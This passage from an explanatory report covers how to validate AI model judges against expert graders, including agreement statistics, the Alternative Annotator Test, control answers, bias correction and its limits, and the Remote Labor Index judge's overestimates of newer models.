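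The models' closeness reflects a shared reading of the regulation and doesn't show that they were more accurate than the examiners. The examiners agreed about what the essay contained but disagreed about which rule to apply. The strict rule gives a mark of about 1 and the generous rule about 7 or 8, so neither would produce the examiners' average of 5.3. That average would be the best estimate of the true mark, and the models would look very accurate, if the examiners had been making random errors around that mark.

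More examiners could show how common each reading is, but only the Bar Council can decide which is correct. An evaluator who finds such a split should get a decision and add it to the rubric before testing any judge. Otherwise, an evaluator who chooses the judge that agrees best with the average examiner will tend to adopt the majority's reading, even though no one has decided that it is correct.

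### Agreement between experts is not a ceiling

On professional work outside law, model graders can agree with experts less often than experts agree with each other. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. On 220 of these tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

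They scored each verdict 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the professional and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H and A,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

On average, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures, and the five-point gap between them, should be compared with what a very crude grader would achieve. The best candidate, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, so a grader that always preferred the professional would agree with experts at least 52% of the time on that candidate, and more often on weaker ones.

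The gap in accuracy may also be larger than the gap in agreement. Suppose each comparison has one right verdict, there are no ties, and everyone's errors are independent. Two experts who are each right 82% of the time would then agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). A grader that is right 74% of the time would agree with one of these experts about 65% of the time (0.74 × 0.82 + 0.26 × 0.18). These results are close to the reported figures, so the five-point gap in agreement could reflect an eight-point gap in accuracy.

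In the same example, a perfect grader would agree with an expert 82% of the time, well above the rate at which experts agree with each other. A judge that matches the experts' rate may therefore still have room to improve. The calculation doesn't apply where experts legitimately want different things, as they may when weighing a document's layout against its contents.

The grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it couldn't grade them reliably, for example when grading required internet access.

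### The graded sample

To validate a judge, an evaluator needs expert grades for a random sample of the responses the judge will grade. The experts shouldn't see the judge's grades, and at least two of them should grade part of the sample, so that the evaluator can tell the judge's errors from the experts' disagreements.

The number of expert grades needed depends on which error rate the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose experts grade 100 responses and find 20 of them wrong, and the judge passed 10 of those 20. The judge's estimated false acceptance rate is then 50%, but an estimate based on only 20 wrong responses is typically off by about 11 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points would take about 100 wrong responses, which means about 500 expert grades. The false rejection rate is much easier to measure in this example because 80 of every 100 responses are correct.

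The evaluator then has to decide whether the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing it with individual experts. The test needs at least three experts, and usually 50 to 100 responses:

1. Leave out one expert. For each response, measure how close that expert's grade is to the remaining experts' grades, and how close the judge's grade is to them.
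2. Calculate the expert's lead, which is the share of responses on which the expert was closer minus the share on which the judge was closer.
3. Test whether the lead is significantly smaller than an allowance for the expert's higher cost. The researchers use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Do the same for every other expert, with a stricter threshold for significance because there are several tests.
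5. Accept the judge if it passes the test against at least half of the experts.

Suppose that on 100 responses an expert is closer to the others 24 times, the judge is closer 20 times, and they tie 56 times. The expert's lead is 0.04. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is

(0.04 − 0.20) / (0.66 / √100) ≈ −2.4

where 0.66 is the standard deviation of the result on one response. If the figures are the same for all three experts, the judge passes. With the same proportions on 50 responses, the statistic is about −1.7 and the judge narrowly fails. Passing doesn't mean that the judge is as good as the experts, because in this example it was slightly worse than each of them. It means the judge is close enough to be worth using at its lower price, and the evaluator chooses how close that is. For a legal opinion on which a client will rely, an allowance of 0.2 may be too generous.

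The researchers tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some choice of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the chat benchmark behind the best-known claim that judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Within a single task on images of skin lesions, the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. An evaluator who needs grades for accuracy should therefore test the judge on accuracy, since a pass on overall quality may come from easier qualities such as fluency.

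### What the test rewards

The test measures how close a judge is to the group of experts. The disputed Thai essay shows why this can differ from being right. The test measures distance between numerical grades as the square root of the average squared difference, which gives these results for a judge that awards 5.5:

| Examiner left out | Remaining marks | Examiner's distance | Judge's distance |
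|---|---|---|---|
| Gave 1 | 7 and 8 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Gave 7 | 1 and 8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Gave 8 | 1 and 7 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The judge beats all three examiners with a mark that none of them would have given. Calderon and colleagues prove that, with this measure of distance, a judge that always gave the experts' mean would do at least as well as every expert on every response. That is sensible when experts differ by chance, but it rewards compromise when they follow different rules. Across a whole sample, though, strong disagreement usually makes a judge less likely to pass, because the remaining experts' grades become a noisy standard. The researchers consider this useful because it can expose unclear guidelines.

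*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to samples in which different people graded different responses. It repeatedly draws a few human grades for each response, replaces one of them with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group gets meaningfully worse. About 100 responses are often enough. Models pass in about half of the setups, and whether they pass depends mainly on the task.

This test can also favour a judge that takes a middle position. Agreement among the three Thai examiners is 0.36. Replacing the strict examiner with Claude Opus 4.6 would raise it to 0.72, while replacing one of the others would raise it to 0.39 or 0.44. Fifteen essays are too few for a proper test, but the example shows why an evaluator should read the experts' reasons before relying on a statistical result.

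### Control answers

Some checks need no new expert grades, because the evaluator already knows what grade an answer should get. *GPBam*, the benchmark of German public law exams, used three such control answers for each of its 81 cases: the case's own reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. The panel's median score was 100 for every case's own reference solution and 0 for both kinds of useless answer.

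These results rule out some gross failures, such as a judge that rewards any long, well-structured text in legal German. But the judges had the reference solution in their prompts, so they could recognise a copy of it or an off-topic answer without any legal judgement. The researchers note that the controls cover only the ends of the scale.

Real answers fall in between, and the judges disagreed most about the good ones. Their average scores for Claude Opus 5, the strongest candidate, ranged from 70 to 90, a spread of 20.4 points, compared with at most 4.6 points for each of the four weakest candidates. When Claude Opus 5 graded 21 of the essays as an outside check, its rankings were similar to the panel's, with a correlation of 0.85. But its scores rose by only about 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the panel's. It took off more for invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions,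 which are serious errors in a legal opinion.

No human has graded the *GPBam* essays, so nobody knows whether the panel's grades or Claude Opus 5's were closer to those an examiner would give. A few human grades might not settle the question, because markers can disagree widely. In earlier research the paper cites, many markers graded the same German law exam answers, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

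More demanding controls would test the middle of the scale. An expert could take a sound legal opinion and reverse one conclusion, remove one necessary step, or replace a real provision with an invented one. The expert would then check that the grade falls by a suitable amount. A second sound opinion that uses different reasoning would test whether the judge is too strict. Experts need time to write these controls, but the evaluator can reuse them with every new judge. They can't replace a sample of real responses, because a candidate may make mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

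### Correcting the judge's average

An evaluator who only wants a candidate's average score can use a biased judge and correct for the bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, study a standard method called prediction-powered inference. Experts grade a small random sample that the judge also grades, while the judge alone grades a much larger set:

corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert grade − judge grade) on the sample

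The judge in this report's first worked example passed 76 of 80 correct responses and 10 of 20 wrong ones. It passed 86 of the 100 responses, while the experts passed 80, so the average difference is −6 percentage points. If the judge passes 85% of another 5,000 responses, the corrected average is 85 − 6 = 79%.

The uncorrected 85% has a random error of only about half a point, but it is probably about 6 points too high. The corrected figure has no systematic error, but its random error is about 3.7 points because the evaluator estimated the correction from only 100 responses. The experts' 100 grades alone would give 80%, with a random error of 4.0 points, so adding the judge's 5,000 grades reduces the random error by only about 0.3 points.

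A refinement gives the judge's grades less weight when they are less informative. Here the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the random error to about 3.4 points. Matching that precision with experts alone would take about 136 grades, so using the judge saves about 36 expert grades for every 100 still needed.

Even a judge that usually agrees with experts needs correction. A judge that agrees with them 90% of the time could score one candidate 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, so without further information its ranking is reliable only for candidates more than 20 points apart. Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models of mid-2024 on a multiple-choice test, using Llama 3 70B's answers in place of the correct ones. Llama 3 70B was right 79% of the time, but the resulting order was very different from the one based on the correct answers.

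### Why correction at best halves the work

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such correction can save. If expert and judge grades have a correlation of ρ, then n expert grades combined with any number of judge grades are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades alone. The judge can account for a share ρ² of the variation in the experts' grades, and the experts have to supply the rest. The researchers then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's own score. In that case, correction at best halves the number of expert grades needed.

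An example shows why. Suppose a candidate answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts match the experts' on 90 of the responses. The judge has then made 10 mistakes, as many as the candidate. What those mistakes cost depends on which responses they affect:

| The judge's 10 mistakes | Responses it fails | What 100 expert grades are worth with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| It fails 10 correct responses | 20, of which 10 are wrong | at most 180 |
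| It fails 5 correct responses and passes 5 wrong ones | 10, of which 5 are wrong | at most 125 |
| It passes all 10 wrong responses | 0 | 100 |

Even in the best case, a response that the judge fails is as likely to be right as wrong, so experts still have to check how many of the failures are real. In the worst case, the judge passes every response, so its grades give the evaluator no information. Judges of long answers tend to be lenient, so they often make the less useful kind of mistake, which is passing wrong answers.

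The theorem covers pass-or-fail grades, expert samples drawn uniformly at random, and corrections that don't model how grades depend on the question. The researchers extend a weaker version to judges that give probabilities. The limit loosens as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the candidate. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the bound is a factor of four.

The same limit can apply to hard benchmarks, on which most responses are wrong and no candidate scores above 50%. Swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" leaves the correlation unchanged, so the limit also applies when the judge's agreement with the experts is no higher than the candidate's failure rate.

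In experiments on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, with judges from 2023 and 2024, using a judge could at best reduce the number of expert grades needed by less than half in nearly every case. The exceptions involved strong models judging Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When the researchers divided the questions into groups and sampled from each, the judge still rarely cut the number of expert grades by more than half for leading candidates, compared with using only expert grades sampled in the same way.

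The limit doesn't apply when a good reference answer makes grading much easier than answering. At Claude Opus 5.5's error rates without a reference in the solar cell experiment, 100 expert grades would be worth at most about 145 grades. With the reference, its errors were so rare that 100 expert grades could be worth nearly 3,000. Those questions had a single correct figure, and the saving is likely to be much smaller for legal opinions or investment analyses. Still, where a reliable reference is possible, an expert's time is probably better spent writing it than correcting a judge that doesn't have one.

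Cutting expert grading by even a third or a half can be worthwhile. Each *GDPval* comparison takes more than an hour, so using 100 expert comparisons instead of 200 would save over 100 hours of professional work for each candidate. But the evaluator still needs experts for each new candidate, because the correction depends on the errors the judge makes on that candidate's responses.

### The Remote Labor Index

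A judge tuned on older models can fail badly on newer ones. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as a floor plan, a product design or an animated advertisement, well enough for a client to accept. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, describes an attempt to replace these evaluators with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and judged whether a client would accept the tested agent's work.

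The researchers tuned the judge on four earlier systems, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Humans had accepted 3.3% of these systems' work, so the researchers set a single cut-off at which the judge accepted about 3% too. They then used the same cut-off for two newer models:

| | Humans accepted | Judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
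| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Matching the overall acceptance rate on the earlier systems didn't show that the judge was accepting the right projects. Suppose 3% of the earlier work was acceptable and 4% was attractive but seriously faulty, and the judge accepted 60% of the acceptable work, 30% of the attractive but faulty work and none of the rest. It would accept 1.8% + 1.2% = 3% of all projects, which is the right share. If a newer model produces 6% acceptable work and 45% attractive but faulty work, the same judge accepts 3.6% + 13.5%, or about 17%, though only 6% is acceptable. The judge is as likely as before to accept an attractive but faulty project, but there are now far more of them. The problem gets worse if the newer model's errors are also harder to detect.

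One of GPT-5.5's projects had such a fault. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the project in the right software and inspect the model. The Center for AI Safety argues that agents are still weak at operating such software, so the judge shares this weakness with the agents it grades.

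Correcting the judge's average would have saved only some of the human evaluation. If both acceptance rates for GPT-5.5 cover the same projects, the judge disagreed with the humans on at least 11.6% of them. It therefore agreed with them on at most about 88%, which is below GPT-5.5's failure rate of nearly 94%, so the halving limit applies. Even if the judge accepted every project that the humans accepted, combining its verdicts with 100 human evaluations would have given an estimate no more precise than about 144 human evaluations alone.

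The judge's ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, and it placed both new models far above the earlier ones. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but can't measure absolute ability. The ranking of the two newest models was fragile, though. The judge overestimated GPT-5.5 by 11.7 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.8 by 10.5, while the humans scored them only 2.1 points apart. If the judge had overestimated GPT-5.5 by one more point, it would have reversed their order.

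### When the candidates change

An evaluator testing a new candidate can usually reuse the questions, reference answers, rubric and control answers, unless the new responses expose a fault in them. The evaluator still needs expert grades to recheck everything that depends on what the candidate writes, including the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates, any cut-off score, and the average difference between expert and judge grades.

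With the judge in the worked example, an evaluator could use 100 new expert grades to estimate the average difference to within about 4 percentage points. That many grades would probably have revealed the Remote Labor Index judge's errors of more than 10 points, but they could easily miss a change of 5 points, which is more than enough to reverse the order of two close candidates. To claim a small improvement over the previous model, an evaluator therefore needs several hundred expert grades for each model, or a reference that makes the judge's errors rare.

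Evaluators also need to check how often the experts agree with each other. In *GDPval*, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As candidate models improve, each expert grade may become less informative while the judge's errors become harder to find, and evaluators may need more experts for each response. New candidates may also write answers that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate, like the Thai essay with the right argument and no section number. Someone with authority over the rubric then has to decide how to score them.
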